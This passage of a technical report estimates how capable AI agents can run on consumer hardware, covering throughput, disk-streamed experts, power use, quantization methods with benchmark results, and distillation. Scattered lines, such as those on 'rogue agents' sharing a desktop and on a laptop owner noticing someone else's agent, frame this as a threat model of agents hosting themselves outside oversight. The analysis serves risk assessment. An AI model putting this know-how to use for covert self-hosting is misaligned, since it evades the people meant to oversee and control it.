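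A task also takes longer when the model reasons more. Artificial Analysis estimates 28.8 minutes per task for Qwen3.8-27B at its highest reasoning setting. It calculates this by dividing the output tokens by the speed of commercial providers, 64 tokens a second, rather than timing the agent, which implies about 110,000 tokens per task. An M5 Mac without a draft model would need over 100 minutes to write that many, and Kim's set-up would need about 25 minutes. At the low setting, the model writes around 80,000 tokens and scores 16 points instead of 20. With reasoning turned off, it writes around 45,000 and scores 10. Reducing reasoning can therefore save time on a slow machine, but turning it off makes the model much less capable.

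### Several agents on one machine

When several agents share a model, the processor can read the weights once and use them to write a token for each agent. This is batching, and it's the main reason data centers can serve models cheaply. It still has to read each agent's own cache, so for N agents the ceiling becomes:

highest total tokens per second = N × bandwidth / (weights + N × cache)

With short contexts, the cache adds little to what the processor reads, and total output grows almost in proportion to the number of agents. On long tasks, it grows more slowly. With Kim's 3-bit file and three agents at 92,000 tokens each on a 32 GB card, the processor would read 28 GB per step instead of 16. An estimate from Kim's timings puts one agent at 65 tokens a second and three agents at about 42 each, or 126 in total, which is less than twice the output of one.

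The Spark is slower but has room for far more cache. The inference program in the forum post reported space for 2.56 million tokens at 8 bits per number, enough for 27 agents with 92,000 tokens each. Without guessing, a single agent at that length can write at most 11 tokens a second. Ten agents can write at most 54 a second in total, about 5 each, and 27 agents at most 72, under 3 each. The total can't exceed 90 however many agents run, because writing each token requires reading one agent's 3 GB cache.

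Batching lets other agents run while one waits for a tool, and it needs no extra hardware. But batching and speculative decoding both use the same idle arithmetic units, so their gains don't simply multiply. A shared-memory desktop used by a population of rogue agents would be better suited to running many slow agents than one fast one.

### Streaming the weights from a disk

A program can also leave most of a model on the solid-state drive and read the experts as it needs them. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Colibrì project runs GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 25 GB of memory. The version it runs uses 4 bits per weight and takes up about 370 GB, according to the file's notes, *GLM-5.2 — colibrì int4 container*. The 1.5 TB that Ferreira gives is the model's size at 16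 bits per weight.

Colibrì's developer explains the design in *Show HN*, a Hacker News post. The roughly 17 billion parameters that the model uses for every token stay in memory and take up 9.9 GB. The experts, at about 19 MB each, stay on the drive. For each token, the model picks 8 of the 256 experts in each of 75 layers, so the program needs roughly 11 GB of experts (75 × 8 × 19 MB). *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)* lists experts of 21.2 MB for the newer GLM-5.3, which raises the total to 12.7 GB per token.

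The formula for the ceiling still applies, with the drive's speed in place of the memory's. At 1 GB a second, reading 11 GB takes 11 seconds. This is consistent with the 0.05 to 0.1 tokens a second that KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports for a cold start. The developer also got about 0.1 tokens a second on a computer with 32 GB of memory.

Better hardware speeds up generation because it can read the drive faster and keep more experts in memory. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* explains that Colibrì loads an expert when a token needs it and keeps recently used ones in memory. The post describes a trial on a workstation with 128 GB of memory, which has room for at most about a third of the experts. KOCPC mentions users' reports of more than 1 token a second on machines with faster drives and more memory. A separate project, described in *GLM 5.2 ds4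 gguf*, reached about 0.4 tokens a second on a PC with a 16 GB gaming card and 30 GB of main memory.

These speeds are close to useless for an agent. Writing 46,000 tokens would take more than five days at 0.1 tokens a second, 32 hours at 0.4 and 13 hours at 1, so even the fastest would far exceed Kim's three-hour limit. Prefill adds more time. A tool result of 300 tokens is long enough to involve nearly all the experts in every layer, so the program has to read most of the 370 GB to process it. At 1 GB a second, this takes about six minutes, and 150 tool results would take 15 hours.

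Colibrì can run a frontier-sized model on an ordinary laptop, but too slowly to make the laptop a practical host for an agent of that size. An agent with no deadline could still use the large model for a few hard questions and leave the many routine steps to a small one.

### Power and heat

Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 575 watts. At that power, ten minutes of writing uses about 0.1 kilowatt-hours, and a whole day uses 13.8, which costs $2.76 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the computer adds to that. The DGX Spark comes with a 240-watt power supply, so it can't use more than 5.8 kilowatt-hours a day.

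The real draw may be lower, since a processor uses less power while it waits for memory. In the comments on *GLM-5.2 – How to Run Locally*, a user who keeps part of the model in main memory reported 160 to 180 watts per graphics card, on cards limited to 300. Another commenter calculated that a home machine running GLM-5.2 at 6 tokens a second would produce about 500,000 tokens a day for $2 of electricity. That could be enough output for about 11 DeepSWE-length tasks a day. These figures are informal, but they suggest that electricity is a small cost for anyone who already has the hardware.

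Heat matters more for small devices, which can only run at full speed for a short time. In the MacStories test, the M5 iPad read 556 tokens a second with the 10,000-token prompt but only 421 with the 16,000-token one. The older M4 iPad didn't slow down on the longer prompt, so the extra work of attention can't fully explain the M5's drop. The tablet may have been heating up, or the pre-release software may have handled long prompts badly. The longer run lasted 38 seconds, while an agent on a long task would keep the chip busy for an hour or more.

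Laptop fans help with the heat but make noise. Chip.pl ran its tests in the laptop's fastest mode, which it described as loud, with no other demanding programs open. It warned that other work on the laptop could slow the model down. The model can also slow down other work, so a laptop's owner would probably notice if someone else's agent were running on it all day.

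## Experiments on compressing weights to fewer bits

A 16 GB graphics card can hold Qwen3.8-27B only if its weights are compressed from 16 bits to about 3 each. Only experiments can show whether the model still works as an agent after that much compression. For years researchers mostly used short tests, on which compression appears to do almost no harm. Results from agent trials in 2025 and 2026 are more mixed, and depend on the compression method, the model and how many mistakes the test allows.

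### Rounding a group of weights

To quantize a model, a program splits its weights into small groups and rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. For example, the largest weight in a group of eight might be 0.60. With 4 bits per weight, the program can use 2^4 = 16 values, spaced 0.08 apart from −0.60 to 0.60. With 2 bits, it can use only four values, −0.60, −0.20, 0.20 and 0.60, which are 0.40 apart.

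| Original | 0.60 | −0.33 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.47 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.44 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
| 2 bits | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The average error is just under 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.10 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, four different weights between 0.05 and 0.29 all become 0.20, and a weight close to zero grows tenfold. A model can still work despite these errors because each layer adds up thousands of weights multiplied by inputs, and many of the errors cancel.

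One unusually large weight can make the rounding too coarse for the rest of its group. If the 0.60 were 6.0, the 16 values available at 4 bits would be 0.8 apart, and the other seven weights would all round to either 0.40 or −0.40.

### Methods that reduce the damage

Rounding each weight to the nearest available value is simple, but other choices can keep the layer's output closer to the original. GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and colleagues presented in 2023, rounds a layer's weights in order and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error. Suppose two inputs are always equal and their weights are 0.05 and 0.10, so together they contribute 0.15 times the input. If the 2-bit values nearest zero are −0.20 and 0.20, nearest rounding turns both weights into 0.20, for a total of 0.40. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.20, subtracts the excess of 0.15 from the second to get −0.05, and rounds that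 to −0.20. The total is 0, which is closer to 0.15, even though the second weight is further from its original value than with nearest rounding.

The program runs the model on sample text, called calibration data, to find out which inputs rise and fall together. AWQ, another common method, uses such data to find the weights that are multiplied by the largest inputs, and scales them so that rounding changes them less.

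Rotation evens out unusually large weights. In its simplest form, it replaces two weights a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A pair of 6.0 and 0.10 becomes 4.31 and 4.17, which are similar in size. In a large block, rotation spreads an outlier across many weights, and their distribution comes close to a bell curve. The inference program applies the matching rotation to the inputs, which leaves the layer's result unchanged except for rounding.

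Trellis codes make better use of the bits. The decoder reads each weight from a window of, for example, 16 bits, and moves the window forward by 2 bits for the next weight. Each weight can take one of about 65,000 values, although the file stores only 2 new bits for it. Because neighbouring windows overlap, not every combination of values is possible, so the compressor searches for the sequence of bits whose decoded values are closest to the original weights.

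For weights on a bell curve with a variance of 1, the lowest average squared error that is theoretically possible with b bits per weight is 2^(−2b), or about 0.063 at 2 bits. Rounding each weight separately to the best four values gives about 0.118. Kim cites 0.069 for trellis codes, about 10 percent above the limit. Better codes can therefore reduce this error only slightly further, and most of the remaining gain has to come from choosing where the errors fall.

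A compression method can give sensitive parts of the model more bits. In Kim's method, NariQ (November 2026), each extra bit per weight cuts a part's predicted loss about fourfold. Suppose two parts have the same size, but an error in part A does ten times as much harm as one in part B. At 3 bits each, their losses might be 10 and 1, for a total of 11. With 4 bits for A and 2 for B, the file stays the same size, but the losses become 2.5 and 4, for a total of 6.5. NariQ chooses the bit widths for all the parts together. It initially assigned 1 bit to 12 parts, but raising them to 2 bits helped far more than predicted, so Kim made 2 bits the minimum for every layer's weight matrices.

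NariQ also varies the number of bits per weight inside the output layer, which has one row of weights for each of 248,320 tokens. Only about 13 percent of these tokens appeared in the text the model wrote during calibration. NariQ gives more bits to the likelier tokens, but Kim kept at least 2 bits for the rare ones because using fewer harmed text that contains them, such as multilingual text. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, also protects sensitive parts. According to its guide *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the large lookup table for short token sequences never goes below 4 bits, because heavier compression would damage the model. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6* describes calibrating on real use cases and keeping important layers at higher precision.

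Developers can also prepare a model for low precision while they train it. In quantization-aware training, the program rounds the weights whenever the model processes text, but applies its corrections to a more precise copy, so the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Moonshot prepared Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights during training.

Even ordinary training affects how well a model tolerates compression later. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2026) examined open models with up to 32 billion parameters at different points in their training. It found that the damage from quantization depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights, and on other training settings. Quantizing two models of the same size to the same number of bits can therefore damage one more than the other.

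### Short tests and long programming tasks

*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evaluations in which 4-bit compression lowered accuracy by only a point or two on standard benchmarks, where a model answers one question at a time. Some 3-bit files do as well. A 3-bit Qwen3.8-27B made with GSQ-RCO, a method from the Austrian research institute ISTA, scored 96.9 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 97.7 percent for the uncompressed model. But when Unsloth tested the same file on DeepSWE, the benchmark of long programming tasks, the compressed model solved only 63 percent as many tasks as the original.

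NariQ is Kim's attempt to close this gap. Kim tested it on DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 software projects. An agent solves a task only if its code passes every test, old and new. Kim ran the compressed models in Claude Code with one attempt per task. Uncompressed, Qwen3.8-27B solved 44 tasks. The NariQ files solved 47 at 3.0 bits, 46 at 2.5 and 33 at 2.0. Kim also ran 82 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. The uncompressed model scored 62.6 percent, and the NariQ files scored 63.8 percent at 3.0 bits, 60.2 at 2.5 and 52.4 at 2.0.

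For other compressed versions of the model, Kim quotes Unsloth's published results. The table compares each file with the uncompressed model in the same harness. It includes KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token and is zero when they agree exactly. If the original gives two tokens 90 and 10 percent and the compressed model gives them 85 and 15, the KL divergence is about 0.011. At 80 and 20, it is about 0.037.

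| File of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per weight | KL on agent sessions | DeepSWE tasks solved | Share of original's DeepSWE tasks | Share of original's Terminal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NariQ | 3.00 | 0.0063 | 47 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 0.0117 | 46 | 105% | 96% |
| Unsloth | 2.85 | 0.0275 | 33 | 72% | 90% |
| GSQ-RCO | 3.00 | 0.0276 | 29 | 63% | 87% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 0.0284 | 33 | 75% | 84% |
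| GSQ-RCO | 2.75 | 0.0435 | 28 | 61% | 72% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 0.0453 | 24.5 | 54% | 75% |
| EXL3 | 2.91 | 0.0484 | 11 | 24% | 73% |
| Unsloth | 2.27 | 0.0593 | 14.5 | 32% | 69% |
| GSQ-RCO | 2.50 | 0.0623 | 19 | 42% | 64% |

The earlier files at or below 3 bits solved at most 72 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, and files between 3.4 and 4.2 bits solved 77 to 93 percent as many. Nvidia's NVFP4 version, at about 4.5 bits, lost at most 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench. In a separate test, it solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the original.

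Kim attributes much of NariQ's advantage to calibration. Many low-bit methods calibrate on short pieces of web text. Kim recorded the uncompressed model working as a coding agent, then tuned the compressed one to give the same next-token probabilities. Only the tokens that the model itself wrote count toward the error:

error = average of KL(original, compressed) over the tokens the model wrote

Long files and tool outputs can make up most of the tokens in an agent's context. The model has to read these tokens but never generates them, so precision used to predict them is wasted. Kim split the recordings by software project and removed every project that also appears in DeepSWE, which makes it unlikely that the files just fit the test.

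The better code matters at least as much as the calibration. During development, switching to trellis codes cut the KL 3.2-fold, and all the later changes together cut it another 2.7-fold. Trellis codes are not enough by themselves, though, since EXL3 also uses them and its 2.91-bit file solved only 11 tasks. The clearest evidence that calibration data matters comes from an earlier 2-bit NariQ file, which scored 77.3 percent on AIME when Kim tuned it only on coding sessions. Adding general text raised the score to 86.0 percent, still well below the original's 97.7 percent.

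These results call for caution because Kim works at Nari Labs, which publishes the files, and tested only one model. Kim also made only one attempt at each of 113 tasks, so chance could have affected the scores considerably. On the share of new tests passed, the 3-bit file scored 1.9 points higher than the original, with a standard error of 3.2, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 8. The 2-bit file's loss of 7.3 points, with a standard error of 3.3, is probably real.

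The comparison with earlier files is weaker still, because Unsloth used a different harness and at least three attempts per task. Kim could have settled the question by running the competing files in Claude Code, but didn't. Kim did measure KL for all the files with the same program. Three files have a KL of about 0.028, and they kept 63, 72 and 75 percent of the original's solved tasks, two of them in Unsloth's harness and one in Kim's. That makes the harness a less likely explanation for NariQ's results. The KL may still make NariQ look better than it is, because Kim measured it on the kind of session that NariQ was tuned for. At 3 bits, NariQ's KL is 4.4 times lower than GSQ-RCO's on agent sessions but only 2.2 times lower on general text. An agent that does office work or talks to people might gain less from NariQ.

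### Failed tool calls that the score hides

Jang and colleagues examined the individual steps of a task as well as its result. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and calls tools to look up or change records. They ran 114 tasks four times each in two simulated settings, a shop and a telephone company, using open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. In all ten combinations of model and setting, the change in the final score between 16 and 4 bits was small enough to be due to chance.

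Compression barely changed Gemma 4 31B's score on the telephone company tasks, which went from 66.7 to 65.4 percent, but the model called tools it didn't have more often. These calls rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent of its tool calls, and from 649 to 1,646 in number. Nearly all of them named real tools that only the customer could use, such as the switch for a phone's airplane mode. The uncompressed model had made the same mistakes less often, and all but three of the 1,646 calls named a tool that it had also wrongly called. At 8 bits, the error rate did not rise.

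The score stayed flat because τ²-bench allows an agent ten failed tool calls before ending the run. The 4-bit agent recovered from failures as often as the original, in 55 percent of cases, so its extra failures mostly just used up more of that allowance. Jang and colleagues then rescored the logged runs with lower limits on failed calls. With a limit of five, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 7.5, and with a limit of two it reached 16.7. Nobody has rerun the test under the stricter limits, and the rescoring revealed a hidden gap in only one of the ten combinations.

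Jang and colleagues attribute the pattern to near-ties. Before it writes a token, the model gives every candidate a score. Rounding the weights shifts these scores slightly, which changes the model's choice only if the shift is larger than the right token's lead over its closest rival. The compressed model therefore picks a forbidden tool more often when that tool's score was already close to a permitted one's. This would explain why Qwen3.6-27B, which almost never made this mistake uncompressed, hardly got worse (0.38 to 0.47 percent of calls). The evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't record the token scores. The explanation also doesn't predict how much the error rate will rise. Gemma 4 26B A4B called unavailable tools as often as its larger sibling before compression, but its rate only rose from 19.3 to 23.1 percent, too little to rule out chance.

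Most of the problem went away when the harness repeated the list of available tools after each failed call and asked for a corrected one. With this change, the 4-bit Gemma 4 31B made 82 wrong calls instead of 1,646, and its score rose to 71.3 percent. Anyone hosting a compressed agent can do the same without using more memory, if they know which mistake to look for.

### Other agent trials at 4 bits

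*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding models on 115 competition problems, three times each. The agents could run their code up to five times before submitting an answer. Neither AWQ nor GPTQ caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Uncompressed, the best model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 13.9 percent of the problems, or 16 per round. At 4 bits it solved 10.7 percent with AWQ and 11.0 percent with GPTQ. That is at least a fifth fewer, but the study is too small to tell whether the drop is real.

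Compression also changed how the agents worked. Over the three rounds, the uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model got 17 correct answers without running any code and 10 after running some. With AWQ, it got 25 correct answers, all after running code. The total hardly changed, but the agent now depended on testing its programs. GPTQ had the opposite effect on Mistral's Devstral Small, reducing its valid use of the tool from 8.7 percent of problems to 1.2 percent.

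*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) also found no loss on longer tasks. Each of its ten tasks asks the agent for an input that crashes a program with a known flaw. The agents had two hours per run and could submit any number of inputs. In 30 runs at each precision, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 18 times at 16 bits, 17 times at 8 and 19 times at 4. A mixture-of-experts model from the same generation succeeded 14, 18 and 15 times at the same three precisions. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 21 times at both 16 and 8 bits. Differences of three or four successes in 30 runs easily arise by chance, so these results also leave open the possibility of a moderate loss.

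*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports the least favourable result at 4 bits. The study compressed 15 models, from small ones to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and tested them on twelve tasks. Performance dropped by only 1 to 3 percent when the models had to plan a workflow or call tools, but by 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications, possibly because an application needs several abilities at once and small weaknesses in each add up. But these are older models, and the later trials don't show a consistent loss of that size at 4 bits.

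### The drop below 3 bits

In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (September 2026) tested three Polish models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, each at six levels of compression, to find where they stop working as agents. The models answered requests in Polish, and a few in English, by calling five English-language weather tools, usually making two to six calls per task. The table shows the share of 67 tasks that each model completed.

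| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 81% | 54% | 72% | 4% |
| Bielik Minitron 7B | 45% | 51% | 46% | 15% |
| PLLuM 8B | 19% | 22% | 22% | 1% |

All three models collapsed between the 3-bit and 2-bit files, although they differ in ability and training. The 11-billion-parameter model's dip at 4 bits has no known cause and may be chance. The files use more bits per weight than their labels suggest. For Llama 3.1 8B, on which PLLuM is based, llama.cpp's developers list about 3.2 bits per weight for the "2-bit" format and about 4.0 for the "3-bit" one. NariQ at 3.0 and 2.5 bits therefore uses fewer bits than the standard format at which these models failed, though on a different and much larger model.

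The models failed in different ways. In 37 of its 64 failures at 2 bits, Bielik 11B answered immediately without calling a tool. Nearly all of these answers contained an invented temperature, forecast or alert, and about half reused the pattern of an example sentence from the model's instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version, which its developers made by pruning and distilling the 11B model, typically went through several steps before it failed. A harness would therefore need a separate check for each kind of failure.

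Prejzner also shows that a test can easily put the threshold in the wrong place. In a first version, the correct answers had awkward decimals, and a model lost the point if it rounded an intermediate result. The collapse seemed to begin between 4 and 3 bits with that scoring, but moved down a step after Prejzner corrected the answers.

Compression to 2 bits can also make models that reason at length before answering much less accurate on harder problems. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to 2 bits with GPTQ. The larger model's accuracy barely changed on easy science questions, from 94.8 to 94.4 percent. On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 93 to 65 percent, and the smaller model's fell from 92.4 to 17.2 percent.

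Many of the wrong answers came from loops, in which the model either repeated itself without reaching an answer or found one and kept checking and restating it until it ran out of tokens. In the group of tests where the 2-bit models became unstable but still got many answers right, the average length of their reasoning grew from about 1,800 tokens to 12,200, so they took longer per question than the original models even though they generated each token faster. For an agent, loops would also fill the cache, the part of memory that a small machine can least spare.

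A rescue program raised Qwen3-8B's score on MATH-500 from 17.2 to 74.2 percent. The program checks for repeated phrases, and when it finds a loop, it takes the last answer the model gave. If there isn't one, it starts again with the uncompressed model. But a machine that needs 2-bit weights usually has no room for the uncompressed model, so a home user would get only the part of the gain that comes from stopping early.

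How well a model works at 2 bits depends partly on the compression method. NariQ's 2-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B still scored 86 percent on AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, while the 2-bit Qwen3-32B scored 17 percent on the 2026 problems, down from 70 percent uncompressed. Qwen3.8-27B is a much stronger model even before compression, so the method doesn't explain the whole difference. Alimaskina and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced methods might avoid some of the failures.

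### Compressing activations and the cache

Most of these experiments compress only the weights. The inference program converts them back to 16-bit numbers before it multiplies them by the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. If the weights and activations both have 4 bits, recent Nvidia chips can do the multiplication in 4 bits, which speeds up prefill. Activations are harder to compress because they change with every input.

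*Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much lower precision reduces agents' performance, averaged over three benchmarks that cover tool calls, memory over long conversations and customer service (τ²-bench). "Prefill only" means the model processed its context in 4-bit arithmetic and generated its answers at 16 bits.

| Model | 16 bits | 4-bit weights and activations | 4 bits in prefill only |
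|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.9 | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3 | 70.4 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 66.1 | 56.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.6 | 76.2 | 77.1 |

Three of the four models lost 4 to 10 points, more than in most trials that reduced only the weights to 4 bits. Lu and colleagues used simple rounding to the nearest value for both weights and activations, so it isn't clear how much of the loss comes from the activations.

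The paper argues that errors do more harm while the model is writing (decode) than while it is reading the prompt (prefill). During prefill the text is fixed, so an error only makes the model's internal record of it less accurate. During decode an error can make the model pick a wrong token, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that mistake. A control experiment gives this argument only weak support, because the difference between the phases was small. On a wider set of tests, Gemma 4 26B A4B averaged 59.9 with 4-bit arithmetic in decode alone and 60.2 with it in prefill alone, while Qwen3-8B averaged 36.7 and 38.3. Using 4-bit arithmetic in either phase alone did less harm than using it in both.

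Mix-Quant wouldn't help much on a home machine, because it needs the 16-bit weights for decode and a second, 4-bit copy for prefill, which together take more memory than the original model. Compressing activations to 8 bits seems safer. In tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues, models with both weights and activations compressed to 8 bits did as well as the originals.

For home users, the cache is the more useful target because it limits how long a task can get. There is little evidence on how compressing it affects an agent. Jang and colleagues kept it at 16 bits, and Kim has not compressed it yet. Alimaskina and colleagues report that going from 16 to 8 bits let a data-center processor handle about twice as many long texts at once. In the same experiments, versions of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B with 4-bit weights and activations lost 0.9 and 3.9 points on reasoning tests, mostly on the harder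 ones. Those scores don't separate the effect of compressing the cache from that of compressing the weights and activations. Short tests could also easily miss the harm, because an error in the cache stays there until the task ends.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. Under almost the same test, 4-bit compression doubled one kind of error in Gemma 4 31B but did not affect Qwen3.6-27B. Jang and colleagues used slightly different compression settings for the two families, but Gemma got the finer setting, so the settings probably don't explain the difference. Model size doesn't reliably predict the damage either. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B's performance dropped much more than Qwen3-32B's, while among the Polish models the largest had the biggest drop. Work by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggests that the details of training matter, and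 users can rarely look those up. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same family.

Calibration differs just as much. Mehboob and colleagues used 256 samples of at most 1,024 tokens each, while Kim used whole agent sessions. Calibration seems to matter a great deal below 3 bits, judging by the change in NariQ's AIME score. No one has compared short and long calibration texts on agent tasks while holding everything else fixed.

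Task length can turn a loss that is too small to measure into a large one. Suppose compression adds a small chance e at each tool call of a mistake from which the agent can't recover. Over n calls, the share of successes that survives is:

share kept = (1 − e)^n

GSQ-RCO's 3-bit file solved 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original, and those tasks take about 150 calls on average. A 0.3 percent chance per call that compression makes the task fail would explain that drop. At the same rate, successes would fall by about 5 percent over 16 calls and by 1.5 percent over five. None of the 4-bit trials could have distinguished a 1.5 percent drop from random variation. This is only a rough model, because real mistakes aren't independent. Still, it shows how a file can match the original on a mathematics test and do much worse on long programming tasks.

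Retries have the opposite effect, because they lower the share of mistakes that make a task fail. García-Carrasco and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts within two hours and found no loss. On τ²-bench, allowing ten failed calls hid damage that would have shown with an allowance of two. Prejzner failed a task for a single badly formed step, even if the model then recovered. An agent that works on its own files can usually try again, but one that sends messages, spends money or logs in to other computers often can't, so the 4-bit scores are probably too optimistic for those jobs.

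The evidence is stronger for some of the machines that could host Qwen3.8-27B than for others. A 24 GB card can hold the model at 4 to 5 bits per weight, where several groups found little or no loss in the final score. A 16 GB card needs about 3 bits, and the claim that a capable agent fits there depends on NariQ, which no one outside Nari Labs has tested yet. Only the 2-bit file fits in 8 GB, and even in Kim's own tests it solved a quarter fewer long tasks than the original model.

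## Experiments on distilling large models into small ones

Distillation makes a small model (the student) more capable by training it on the output of a larger one (the teacher), whereas quantization makes an existing model smaller. The student needs no more memory after this training and generates each token just as fast. Someone with a 24 GB card can therefore run the improved model without better hardware, as long as another party has paid for the training.

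### Three ways to learn from a teacher

Suppose a coding agent has just written "git", the name of a program that tracks changes to code. The teacher assigns "status" a 70 percent chance of being the next word, "diff" 25 percent and "push" 5 percent. The untrained student assigns them 50, 30 and 20 percent.

In the oldest form of distillation, the student learns to match these probabilities. The training program runs both models on the same text and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between them:

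error = sum over all tokens of teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

The error in this example is 0.12. If training moves the student to 65, 27 and 8 percent, the error falls to 0.01. From a single position in the text, the student has learned that "diff" is a sensible alternative and "push" is usually a mistake. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which normally requires having its weights. The two models usually also have to split text into the same tokens.

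A developer with access only to the teacher's answers can train the student on them. If the teacher wrote "status", the error is −log(0.50), or 0.69, and training raises the student's probability for that word. The student learns about "diff" only from other examples where the teacher wrote it, so it needs more text to learn the same thing.

The training text for an agent is a whole session, including the reasoning before each command. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes using eight graphics processors to train Qwen3-8B on 78,000 sessions. Only the agent's own tokens counted toward the error, as in Kim's calibration. The study capped each session's training text at 16,384 tokens, less than a fifth of the median context on DeepSWE.

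On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes and the teacher grades each token:

error = average over the student's tokens of log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

If the student writes "push", the grade is log(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, and training makes the word less likely. If it writes "status", the grade is −0.34 and the word becomes more likely. This corrects the student in situations its own mistakes created, many of which never come up in the teacher's sessions. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote, so this form also normally requires the weights. Someone with access only to the teacher's answers can ask it to grade the student's work, but one grade for a whole answer carries much less information than a grade for each word.

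| Form | Who writes the text | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | The teacher's weights, or a service that reveals all its probabilities |
| Training on the teacher's text | The teacher | The teacher's answers |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's weights, or a service that scores text written by others |

Developers often train a small student model on a larger teacher model's solutions and also have the teacher grade the student's own answers. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student first learned from 20,000 solutions by a 30-billion-parameter teacher. It then wrote four answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, and the teacher graded all 200,000.

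### DeepSeek-R1 and its six students

The best-known experiment trained small models only on text from a large one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers, along with six small models trained on about 800,000 samples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, mostly mathematics and code. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem and kept only the correct ones. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total.

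The paper describes the samples as R1's output, but its appendix says the reasoning samples came from an earlier version of R1 that was still in training, and some of the others came from data from another model, DeepSeek-V3. The models trained on these samples were existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family.

| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
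|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

At 4.5 bits per weight, R1 would take up 377 GB and the 32-billion-parameter student 18 GB. That student would fit on a gaming graphics card, and it came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME 2024. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on mathematics, although GPT-4o is a much larger model that doesn't reason at length. It did far worse than GPT-4o on science, which requires more knowledge.

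DeepSeek also tried to match the distilled model by training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, without a teacher. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes whatever led to a correct answer more likely. After more than 10,000 steps, the model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6 percent for the distilled version. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, it scored 40.2 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for the distilled version.

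The comparison favours distillation because it leaves out the cost of training R1. It also doesn't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve at this size. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B mostly with reinforcement learning, after a short initial phase of training on text from another 32-billion-parameter model. It reached 81.4 percent on AIME 2024, though it started from a newer base model.

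### Grading what the student writes

Alibaba distilled the smaller Qwen3 models in two phases, first on text generated by the teacher models and then on-policy, on text the smaller models generated themselves. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the second phase with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, taken after the first phase, and used only math and code problems.

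| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

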